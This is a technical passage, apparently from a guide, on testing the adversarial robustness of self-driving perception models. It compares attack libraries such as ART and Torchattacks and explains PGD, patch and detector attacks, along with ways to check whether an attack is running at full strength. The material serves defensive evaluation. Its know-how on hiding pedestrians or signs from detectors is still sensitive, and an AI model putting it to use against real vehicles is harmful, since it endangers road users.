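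CleverHans was written to provide reference versions of attacks. Since version 4.0.0 it has supported JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, according to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. Each framework has its own code, and the maintainers give PyTorch priority, so some PyTorch attacks may be missing for JAX. The attacks cover the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and the library also has a folder for defences. The tutorials train a small MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier and attack it with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which makes CleverHans a good place to learn how the attacks work.

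*Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) is a PyTorch-only library of attacks on image classifiers. It covers all four norms but has no defences. Its strength is transfer attacks, because many of its methods are versions of the fast gradient sign method designed to transfer between models.

Adversarial Library, also for PyTorch, is the most specialised of the five and has no defences. PyPI's *Adversarial Library* page lists every attack as white-box. Most of the attacks search for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, using any of the four norms or measures closer to human vision, such as CIEDE2000, which measures how different two colours look to a person. The library also has a function that counts the forward passes and gradient computations an attack used, which are the queries a threat model should limit.

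Adversarial Library also attacks segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, pavement, pedestrian and so on. By default it counts an attack as successful once 99% of the pixels meet the attack's goal. This is a poor criterion for driving, because an attack could erase a pedestrian and still count as a failure. A pedestrian of 20×60 pixels takes up only 2% of a 384×160 image. The tester can supply a mask that selects which pixels to attack, and should use it to measure the pedestrian separately.

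The remaining three projects have narrower uses. BlackboxBench compares query and transfer attacks on image classifiers, so it suits someone who wants to know which attack needs the fewest queries. DeepRobust is a PyTorch library for images and graphs (data made of linked items, such as a social network). A car's camera does not produce such graphs, so half of the library is irrelevant here. AdvBox, from Baidu, supports several frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Its demonstrations, such as a printed T-shirt meant to hide its wearer from a detector, are interesting examples but not a general method for testing a detector.

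### Which threats they cover

"Yes" in the table means the library has at least one attack designed for the threat. "Indirect" means it has few or no attacks designed to transfer, so the tester must rely mostly on ordinary white-box attacks.

| Threat | ART | Foolbox | CleverHans 4 | Torchattacks | Adversarial Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel change | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
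| Query-only attack | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Transfer from a substitute model | indirect | indirect | indirect | yes | indirect |
| Printed patch | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Object detection | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Point cloud | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Audio | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Poisoning | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
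| Extraction | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Privacy inference | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Sensor interference | simulated light only | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| Attack on a whole pipeline | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |

In many rows of the table, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the only library with an entry, so the choice is often between using ART and writing the attack oneself. But even ART has little or nothing in the rows that matter most for a car. Its module index has no attack on point clouds, the lists of three-dimensional points that a lidar produces by timing laser pulses. For sensors, it has LaserAttack, which draws a beam of light into an image and searches for the colour and position that fool the classifier. This simulates only a beam falling on the scene, and does not model glare that blinds a camera,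 or false echoes sent to a lidar.

A "yes" also says nothing about the strength of the attack, which, as Cinà and colleagues found, varies between libraries.

### How ART runs an attack

All the libraries work in roughly the same way, so understanding ART makes the others easy to follow. The example below runs PGD on a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

```python
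classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model, loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 160, 384), nb_classes=43,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0))

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255,
    eps_step=2/255, max_iter=40)

x_adv = attack.generate(x=images, y=labels)
scores = classifier.predict(x_adv)
```

The first command puts the model in a wrapper, which ART calls an estimator. The wrapper gives every model the same functions. One returns the model's scores for a batch of images, and another returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attack written once can therefore run on a PyTorch or a TensorFlow model. An early ART release introduced this design and adapted all the attacks to it, according to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes.

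The second command creates an attack object, which holds the settings but changes nothing yet. At this point ART checks that the wrapper supports the attack. PGD needs gradients, so ART won't create a PGD attack with a wrapper that can only return predictions. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that improves on the Boundary Attack, works with such a wrapper.

For PGD, `generate` takes up to 40 steps of 2/255, getting a new gradient from the wrapper for each, and returns the altered images. The tester then calls `predict` on them and counts the errors.

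The labels in ART's `generate` method are optional. If the tester leaves them out, ART uses the model's own predictions instead, and the attack can end up correcting the model's mistakes. For example, if the model misclassifies a stop sign as a yield sign, PGD pushes the image away from "yield" and may push it to "stop". Supplying the true label prevents this because PGD then pushes the image away from "stop".

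Most mistakes happen when the model doesn't meet the wrapper's requirements. A classifier must return one score per class for each image, and the loss in the example needs these scores to be logits. A model that already ends in a softmax will run without an error, but the loss then applies softmax a second time. With two classes, logits of 5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and a second softmax turns these into 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the first logit to 10 still gives 0.73. Because the loss barely changes with the logits, the attack may fail even against a vulnerable model.

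A model with a single output, such as the probability that the car should brake, doesn't give one score per class. NewReleases' *ART 1.7.0* notes describe support for such binary classifiers, but only with selected attacks. For other attacks, the tester can add a second output for "don't brake".

Normalised inputs can make an attack weaker than the tester intended. Many programs normalise images before the model sees them, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. If the tester gives the wrapper normalised images and leaves ε at 8/255, the attack can change each pixel by only about 1.8 grey levels (0.225 × 8) instead of 8. The tester can avoid this by giving the wrapper images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and letting it normalise them, which ART supports.

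#### Where the defences fit

ART sorts its defences by where they act. A preprocessor changes the input before it reaches the model, for example by compressing the image as a JPEG. A postprocessor changes the output, for example by rounding the probabilities so that an attacker learns less from each query. A trainer trains the model on adversarial examples, and a transformer turns an existing model into a new one. A detector tries to flag suspicious inputs, and NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* notes include a recent one called BEYOND. ART can also wrap a model so that it returns a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated size limit alters the answer.

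Where the tester attaches a preprocessor determines what the attacker knows. If the tester puts it inside the wrapper, the attack targets the model and the defence together. If the tester computes the attack on the bare model and compresses the images afterwards, the attacker is unaware of the defence, which usually makes the defence look more effective. A report on a defence should state which method the tester used.

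### Why a count of attacks is a poor measure

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's home page advertises 39 attack modules, while its module index has 56 entries for evasion alone. Neither count is a good measure of what the library covers. PGD appears four times in the index, as a general version and as separate NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and the adversarial patch also appears four times. Merging entries that differ only in framework leaves 47 evasion attacks.

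Of those 47, at least 13 use gradients to find a small change to a single image, and another 9 do so using only the model's outputs. These 22 attacks cover the first two rows of the table. They are all fixed-budget or minimum-norm attacks, and differ in which norm they use and how they search. If every search were perfect, all attacks of the same kind with the same norm would give the same result, so one would be enough. Adding another optimiser to a library therefore only improves an estimate that the library could already make. Adding a patch attack extends what a tester can examine, because it changes which images the attacker may produce.

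Torchattacks' documentation lists 37 attacks. Twelve have FGSM (fast gradient sign method) in their names, and nine have PGD (projected gradient descent). Another entry returns the image unchanged, and one adds random noise. An older list from Foolbox also includes random noise, reduced contrast and inverted colours. These entries are useful as controls, since a PGD attack that does no better than random noise of the same size probably has a bug, but they shouldn't count as attacks in a comparison of libraries.

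Adding up the totals from different libraries is even less reliable, because the same code can appear in several projects' lists. PyPI's *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* page shows how to call Foolbox's and ART's attacks from within Torchattacks. SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.evasion.foolbox_attacks package* is a set of wrappers for attacks already in Foolbox.

Running several optimisers on the same problem helps because none of them finds the worst image every time. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 60 of 100, and another on images 41 to 80. Their separate success rates are 60% and 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80% of the images. The tester should therefore count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it. Two or three attacks that search in different ways are usually more useful than ten variants of PGD.

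### Which projects still get updates

Adversarial Library is the most active of the four projects with clear recent records. Its Zenodo archive record, *Adversarial Library* (2026), dates version 0.2.7 to 30 May, and version 0.2.8 followed in June. ART is updated more slowly. Version 1.20.1, from July 2025, was still the latest in June 2026, according to the Python download counter Pepy. OpenTrain, another tracker, dates the last code change to 12 December 2025.

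Development of Foolbox and CleverHans has more or less stopped. Foolbox's latest release, 3.3.4, came out in March 2024, and its code did not change in the year before Ecosyste.ms last checked it, according to the site's *Foolbox Native* page. CleverHans is still at version 4.0.0, and its code last changed in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. The maintainers tested CleverHans with Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, and Foolbox was tested with PyTorch 1.10.1. Adversarial Library, by comparison, requires PyTorch 2.0 or later.

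An inactive library can still be good. The formula for PGD hasn't changed since 2017, and Foolbox's developers expect the library to work with newer versions of the frameworks. But an old library may conflict with the software that the perception model needs, or lack newer attacks. Before choosing Torchattacks, DeepRobust, AdvBox or BlackboxBench, a tester should look up the date of the last release and try a small PGD test or query attack in the environment where the model already runs. This takes an hour at most, and the tester will learn more from it than from a badge on a web page.

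An actively maintained library can still have serious security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1. The flaw is in the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on many computers. This component executes text from certain settings as Python code, so an attacker who controls those settings can take over the machine. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists this flaw and two similar ones, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One of the other two lets a manipulated model file run code when ART loads it.

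A tester who runs ART directly on a workstation doesn't use the Kubeflow component. But testers often load files from strangers, and they should do so on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

Comparison tables from 2020 are now useful only as history, because they may mark features as missing that the libraries have since added. ART reached version 1.4 that year. According to IBM Research's announcement, this was one year after version 1.0 had extended the library from neural networks to conventional models and tabular data. Later versions added object tracking (1.8.0) and poisoning attacks on object detectors (1.14.0), according to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes. Adversarial Library gained its segmentation attacks in May 2023 (*Adversarial Library*, 2023).

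A library's documentation may list features that have since been removed. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes, that version added support for recent models in the YOLO family of object detectors but removed TensorFlow 1 and MXNet support, along with attacks that existed only for those frameworks. In June 2026, ART's own module index still named both frameworks and omitted two evasion attacks from version 1.19.0. CleverHans dropped TensorFlow 1 with version 4.0.0, though it keeps the older code in a separate folder. Anyone repeating an old experiment should install the version the original used.

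The version also matters when reading other people's results. Version 1.20.1 accounted for only 63% of ART downloads in the three months before Pepy's June 2026 figures, so "tested with ART" without a version number could refer to quite different software.

### Choosing for a classifier, a detector and a driving agent

The choice of library for an **image classifier** depends largely on the model's framework. For PyTorch models, Adversarial Library is a good starting point for white-box tests because its code is current and it can measure the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Torchattacks is the better choice if the attacker has only a substitute model. For JAX models, Foolbox is the practical option despite its age. If the attacker can only send queries, the tester can use Foolbox or ART. The tester should set the query limit from the threat model rather than accept the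 default.

None of this covers the attacker with the printed patch. To simulate this attacker, the tester would use ART's patch attack on the substitute network, then show the patch to the real classifier. ART can also vary brightness, contrast, rotation and zoom while it computes an attack, which matters for an object that a moving camera will see from several distances.

For an **object detector**, ART is the only one of the five libraries with suitable attacks. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so it needs a different wrapper from a classifier. ART's patch attacks for detectors include DPatch and RobustDPatch. ART also lists ShapeShifter, an attack that produced printable stop signs, but implemented it for TensorFlow 1 and probably removed it in version 1.20.0. A tester should check that ShapeShifter is available before planning a test around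 it.

The tester also has to decide what counts as success. HEART's *Attack Types*, part of the documentation for an extension of ART, distinguishes attacks that hide an object, make the detector report one that isn't there, move an object's bounding box, or change its class. Other attacks make the detector report so many objects that it runs out of memory or responds too slowly. A single success rate for all of these would mean little, because a hidden pedestrian may cause a collision, while an invented one may cause needless braking.

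A **driving agent** is harder to test because no library in the comparison attacks a whole pipeline. Testers usually isolate and attack the component that the attacker can influence. For the imaginary car, this is the sign classifier or a detector, which ART can wrap. The tester then has to feed the altered images back into the agent where camera images enter, and measure what the car does. ART doesn't provide the simulator connection or a way to check whether the car stopped.

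Some agents use one network that turns an image directly into a steering angle. Such a network has no classes, so the tester has to define a wrong answer another way, such as an error of more than five degrees. ART has wrappers for models that return a number, but the tester must check which attacks accept them. Sorting the angles into "left", "straight" and "right" would make every classification attack available, but it would hide small errors that gradually take the car out of its lane.

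The tester could instead treat the entire agent as a black box, writing a function that runs a simulated approach to a stop sign and returns "stopped" or "did not stop", then giving it to a decision-based attack from ART or Foolbox. This works in principle, but each query requires a complete simulated drive. If one approach takes a minute, an attack with 1,000 queries takes almost 17 hours for a single scene. The simulator must also return the same result for the same input. If random traffic sometimes changes whether the car stops, the attack will keep changes to the input that only appeared to work by chance.

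For most agents, using ART on the perception model and writing the rest of the test by hand is more practical. Testers should allow much more time for connecting ART to the agent than for running the attack.

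## Checking that a library attack works at full strength

Suppose a tester runs ART's PGD on the sign classifier with ε = 8/255, and the classifier still identifies 70% of the altered signs correctly. This share is called the robust accuracy. The classifier may be hard to fool, or the attack may have stopped too early, followed a useless gradient or run into a bug. The tester can't tell which from the robust accuracy alone.

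A tester can easily verify a successful attack by checking that the altered image is within the budget, that its pixel values are valid and that the model gets it wrong. The tester has no comparable check for a failed attack, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst change within the budget. A fault that weakens the attack raises the measured accuracy, and it can easily go unnoticed because testers usually hope for a high figure.

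### What went wrong in DeepSec

DeepSec, a 2019 platform that tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models, is an early example of a toolkit with flawed attacks. Its developers had rewritten published attacks to fit one interface, much as library developers do. Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* and found at least one significant flaw in each.

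| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's code, on DeepSec's model) |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels strongly | 76% | 95% (CleverHans) |
| BIM, a forerunner of PGD, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% (earlier published results) |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% (earlier published results) |

The figures for the fast gradient sign method are the most convincing, because both come from the same model. For BIM and PGD, Carlini compared DeepSec with results from an earlier paper, so differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

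Some of the errors were visible in DeepSec's own tables. On the MNIST digits, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. A working attack would succeed at least as often with the larger budget, because every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6. Another table gave a weak attack a success rate of 39% and its stronger, iterative version 16.3%, but DeepSec had calculated the two rates from different numbers of images. The weak attack had fooled about 52 of 134 images, and the iterative one 163 of 1,000.

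DeepSec also reported no error bars. Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient sign attack 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

CleverHans already had correct versions of all these attacks, but DeepSec's developers had not compared their code with it. Carlini thinks rewriting an attack from scratch is valuable, as long as the programmer then checks the results against an existing implementation.

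### Warning signs during an attack

The same year, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended a long list of checks. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), the checks were hard to apply, and 13 defences published afterwards still had inflated robustness figures. Pintor and colleagues therefore wrote code that monitors an attack as it runs and checks for six warning signs of failure.

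| Warning sign | How the code detects it | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | a processing step without a derivative, or numerical rounding | replace that step's derivative with an approximation |
| Unstable loss | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | randomness in the model, or a jagged loss | average the loss over many nearby points |
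| Lost success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned an image that fails | the code returns its last point | return the best point |
| Unfinished search | at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | too few steps, or steps that are too small | change either setting |
| Success on a substitute only | the image fools the attacked model but not the tested one | the attack ignored part of the system | include that part in the attack |
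| Failure without a limit | the attack fails even with an unlimited ε | the search is stuck where the loss is flat | use another loss |

If the loss rises by 4.0 over a whole run and by 0.1 during the last ten steps, those steps account for 0.1 / 4.0 = 2.5% of the rise, and the attack needs more steps.

The order of the checks saves computing time. Before the full run, the tester looks for missing gradients and an unstable loss on about ten images, because either would make the run pointless. The next three checks use data from the full run. If the library attack still fails and nothing else explains the failure, the tester runs the unlimited attack last, on a few images.

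The lost successes were a new finding by Pintor and colleagues, who traced them to a flaw in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Anyone who installs CleverHans today still gets the flawed version. The other three libraries have had newer releases, so a tester should check the installed version for the flaw. The flaw matters most when the loss is jagged. In the original tests of two defences with unstable gradients, PGD lost a success on 23% and 33% of the images. The check found no lost successes on an undefended network or on one trained with adversarial examples. A tester can get around the flaw by wrapping the model in code that saves every input the model gets wrong.

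Pintor and colleagues then repeated the tests of seven published defences. They used 100 images for each, so one percentage point is one image. Several defences had looked strong only because of the attack's settings:

- A group of networks trained to differ from each other had a robust accuracy of 48% against PGD with 10 steps, and 0% with 100 steps. The original steps were 0.003 long and ε was 0.031, so ten steps could not even reach the edge of the budget.
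- A defence that detects adversarial examples scored 77% against a home-made PGD that used the gradient itself instead of its sign. The gradients were so small that the image hardly moved. Standard PGD with more steps brought the figure down to 1%.
- A network trained by a method called defensive distillation scored 95%. Its softmax output was so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient vanished. When the attack used the logits instead, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

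Ten steps are still common. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) calls ten-step PGD the standard convention and uses it, but runs the attack five times with each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and keeps the best result. Ten steps of ε/10 only just reach the edge of the budget.

The choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. Pintor and colleagues also tried APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses: cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the difference of logits ratio (DLR). DLR takes the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten therefore leaves DLR unchanged, but it can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Against the distilled network, APGD left a robust accuracy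 of 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Against the detector, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Testing with only one of these losses, whichever it is, can therefore greatly overestimate a model's robustness.

Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that none are left. An attack that triggers no warning may still be weaker than another one.

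### The same attack from different libraries

Warning signs help a tester check one attack on one model, but choosing which library's code to start with requires a comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. The code came from six libraries (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, Adversarial Library and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' inventors where they had published it. The targets were five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet image classifiers, including one undefended model in each group.

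Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward passes and gradient computations, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. A wrapper around the model counts the queries. Once they run out, it returns the correct answer and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, so the score doesn't show whether the attack itself would have lost a success it had already found. A tester who calls the same library directly may therefore get worse results than its score suggests.

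PGD and other fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest change, so Cinà and colleagues ran each one at ten values of ε. They doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one value that failed and one that worked, then narrowed the gap. The ten runs shared the 2,000 queries, leaving about 100 steps each.

#### The optimality score

The benchmark's score, called optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The score is

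optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and A is the area under the curve of the attack being scored. A* is the area under an ideal curve, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. The ideal curve reaches zero at ε₀.

For example, take four images that the model classifies correctly, so ρ = 1. The smallest changes that any attack found for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ε₀ = 4. The area A* is the average of these four changes, 2.5. The attack being scored needs changes of 1, 2 and 4 for three of the images and fails on the last, which counts as 4. Its area is 2.75, and its score is (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.83, or 83%. At ε = 2, this attack and the ideal both fool half of the images, so a success rate measured only at that value would not show the difference between them.

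A score of 100% means only that an attack matched the best of its competitors on every image. A better attack could exist, and adding it to the benchmark would lower the other scores. No attack reached 100% on average. Nearly all the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the length of a step, and many shorten their steps as the attack proceeds.

#### Large gaps and their causes

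The most striking gap is for APGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget, where the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues trace this to the number of restarts, meaning repeated runs from different starting points. ART makes five by default, while the original code makes one. Five runs at the same ε use up the queries before the search reaches smaller values of ε.

If that is right, the low score is weak evidence of how ART performs at a single ε with no query limit, where extra restarts help. But restarts may not fully explain the score. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's APGD scored 95.8% with an ℓ2 budget but only 12% with an ℓ1 budget. The 90.9% came from a variant that APGD's inventors had adapted to ℓ1, and a tester who needs an ℓ1 attack should use that variant.

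On ImageNet, the original APGD scored only 36.2% for ℓ2 and 39.1% for ℓ∞, against 95.9% and 97% for Adversarial Library's version. The original used cross-entropy loss, while Adversarial Library uses DLR loss by default. Cinà and colleagues noted this difference but did not report a test that changed only the loss. On CIFAR-10 the two versions did about equally well, so a comparison on one dataset may not hold for another.

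Differences between versions of plain PGD are much smaller. The table gives optimality scores, in percent, for ℓ∞ PGD on the five CIFAR-10 models, taken from Cinà and colleagues' detailed results. The averages in the last column are calculated from these scores.

| Library | No defence | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
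|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 89.4 |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 |
| ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 88.2 |

ART has the lowest average but the best score on two of the five models. With an ℓ2 budget, the order can change completely. On the model with adversarial training and extra data, ART's PGD scored 93.3% and Adversarial Library's scored 29.4%. No library is best for every norm and model, so a tester should look up the particular attack and norm.

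#### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues describe three crashes. The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack, a minimum-norm method, stops if any starting image fails to fool the model. Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on a batch in which a label equals the number of classes. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, can crash when it brings a perturbation back within its limits. Foolbox has had no release since AttackBench first appeared, so this crash may still happen. The quickest way to check for the other two is a trial run on a small batch with the installed version.

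Torchattacks' APGD failed without crashing when the benchmark ran it on CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128. It made one forward pass, computed no gradients and returned. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is the model's error rate without an attack. When run on one image at a time, the ℓ∞ version did as well as the original code, so the cause must have to do with batches, either in Torchattacks or in how it interacts with the benchmark's wrapper. A tester who ran into the same problem would report a robust accuracy of about 95% for an undefended model.

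The benchmark's tables list an optimality of 66% for this failed run, although the formula should give 0 for an attack that finds nothing. Optimality scores are therefore unreliable for attacks with low success rates, so readers should check the success rate first.

AttackBench covers only untargeted, gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, almost all run with default settings. A tester therefore can't use it to judge whether ART's patch attack is any good, or to find which attack works best on an object detector. In the later summary *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues also warn against using library attacks without validation, especially in safety-critical applications.

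### A debugging procedure

The five checks below need about 100 images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. A tester should run them before the main test, because the result of each check can change the main test's settings.

The tester runs the attack with ε at 0, at a few small values, and at larger ones up to 1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At ε = 0 the model must get every image right. If it doesn't, the wrapper is changing the images, perhaps by normalising them twice. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, which the model assigns to a single class. With 43 equally common road signs, robust accuracy should then be at most about 2%. If it stays well above that, the attack is broken. For a patch attack, the tester instead enlarges the patch until it covers the whole image.

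Robust accuracy should also never rise as ε grows. When Pintor and colleagues used APGD to attack a model with confidence-calibrated training, its robust accuracy was 90% at ε = 8/255 (0.031). In AttackBench, a model trained by the same method lost all its accuracy by about ε = 0.004. The benchmark's search started at 1/255, where the attack worked, so there was little need to try larger values. An image that fools the model at 0.004 is also within a budget of 0.031, so the 90% was almost certainly far too high. The tester should therefore count an attack on an image as successful at every ε above the smallest one that worked.

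A tester can compare two implementations of the attack by running both with the same images, labels, loss, ε, step size and number of steps, and with random starts switched off if possible. If the results differ by more than a few images, one version probably has a different default or a bug. The first settings to check are the number of restarts and the loss, which Cinà and colleagues found were behind the large gaps for APGD. Agreement is weaker evidence because the same problem can affect both versions. Four libraries had the same lost-success flaw, and a model that wrongly ends in a softmax weakens attacks from all of them.

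The tester plots the loss at each step for about ten images. In a healthy run, the loss rises quickly and then levels off. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. If it is flat from the start, the gradient is usually zero, often because a softmax is in the wrong place. If it jumps up and down, the steps are too large or the model's output is unstable. The tester can also run the attack with ten times as many steps. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) went from 100 to 1,000 steps, found only a marginal drop in robust accuracy and concluded that the attack had reached full strength.

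**Restarts can strengthen the attack.** When the loss levels off, PGD has reached a peak, but another starting point may lead to a higher one. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, for which the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

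An attack with 1,000 restarts takes 1,000 times as many queries as an attack with one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most against models trained for robustness. A practical rule is to start with five or ten restarts and continue until the last few fool no new images. While restarts still fool new images, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

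Testing an attack on a model that uses randomness requires a control. If the model misclassifies a certain unaltered image 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, even without an attack. The tester should classify the original images as many times as the attacked ones and compare the two error rates.

**A tester can also run an attack that doesn't use gradients**, such as ART's Square Attack, which changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It uses less information than PGD, so it should do worse. If it succeeds on images where PGD failed, the gradients are probably misleading, and the tester should look for the part of the model that makes them so. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, marks a result as possibly flawed if Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. Even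 simple random search, which *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes among its tests, can reveal that PGD is failing badly.

A gradient-free attack can beat a gradient-based one even when the model's gradients are good. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents a gradient-free attack for networks built from piecewise linear units. It matched or clearly beat PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, partly because it doesn't depend on a well-chosen step size. The tester should therefore rerun PGD with different step sizes before blaming the model. If the gradient-free attack finds nothing new, that is only mild reassurance, since such attacks need many queries and often miss adversarial examples.

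## Attacking perception: pixels, patches and point clouds

The checks in the previous section are for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Most of a car's perception software, including object detectors, segmentation models and lidar detectors, can give many answers per image or scan. Attacks on these models need a different loss and a different measure of success, and the attacker can tamper with different parts of the input.

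| Target | Output | Errors counted by the loss | Usual measure | What someone at the roadside can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classifier | one score per class | wrong class | error rate | the sign |
| Camera detector | boxes, each with a class and a confidence score | wrong class, misplaced box, missed or invented object | mean average precision | the object, or anything else in view |
| Segmentation model | one class per pixel | wrong class, averaged over pixels | intersection over union | any surface in view |
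| Lidar detector | 3D boxes with a size, direction and class | as for a camera detector | mean average precision | the shape and position of objects, or the laser echoes |

A sign classifier usually gets a small crop showing only the sign, so a patch has to be on the sign itself. A detector gets the whole frame, and a patch can affect objects it doesn't touch. HEART's *Overview*, a guide to patch attacks, reproduces aerial photographs in which patches next to parked planes hid the planes from a detector, as did patches on top of them.

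### The loss and the score of a detector

A classifier attack, such as torchattacks' FFGSM (a variant of the fast gradient sign method), usually takes one class label per image. A detector attack needs a list of boxes and classes for each image, and a wrapper that can turn them into a loss. HEART uses four such wrappers from ART. One is general, and the others are for three common detector designs: Faster R-CNN, YOLO and detection transformers.

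Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and its loss has four parts. Two cover the positions of the proposed region and the final box, the third covers whether a region contains any object, and the fourth covers its class. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.object_detection*, ART uses all four by default, but the tester can choose among them. An attack that raises the sum may succeed by making the detector report cars where there are none, such as in the sky. If the threat is a missed stop sign, the tester can drop the two position losses, or run a targeted attack towards a list of boxes that omits the stop sign.

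YOLO models need extra care because they normally return boxes but no loss. Armory's `model.object_detection` package has a YOLOv5 wrapper that returns the loss when the model is in training mode and is given the ground-truth boxes, as ART requires.

Mean average precision (mAP) replaces the error rate. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. The tester ranks all predicted boxes of one class from most to least confident. At each correct box, the precision is the share of boxes up to that point that were correct. The average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects of that class, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

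Suppose a test set has four pedestrians and the detector reports five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The detector missed the fourth pedestrian, which adds zero to the sum, so the average precision is 2.75 / 4 = 0.69.

Average precision is better suited to comparing detectors than to testing safety. If a detector finds 100 of 100 pedestrians and an attack hides the one in front of the car, average precision falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. False boxes with lower confidence than every correct box don't reduce it at all, although the car may brake for them. The tester should also report how often the detector missed the object named in the threat model, at the confidence threshold the car uses.

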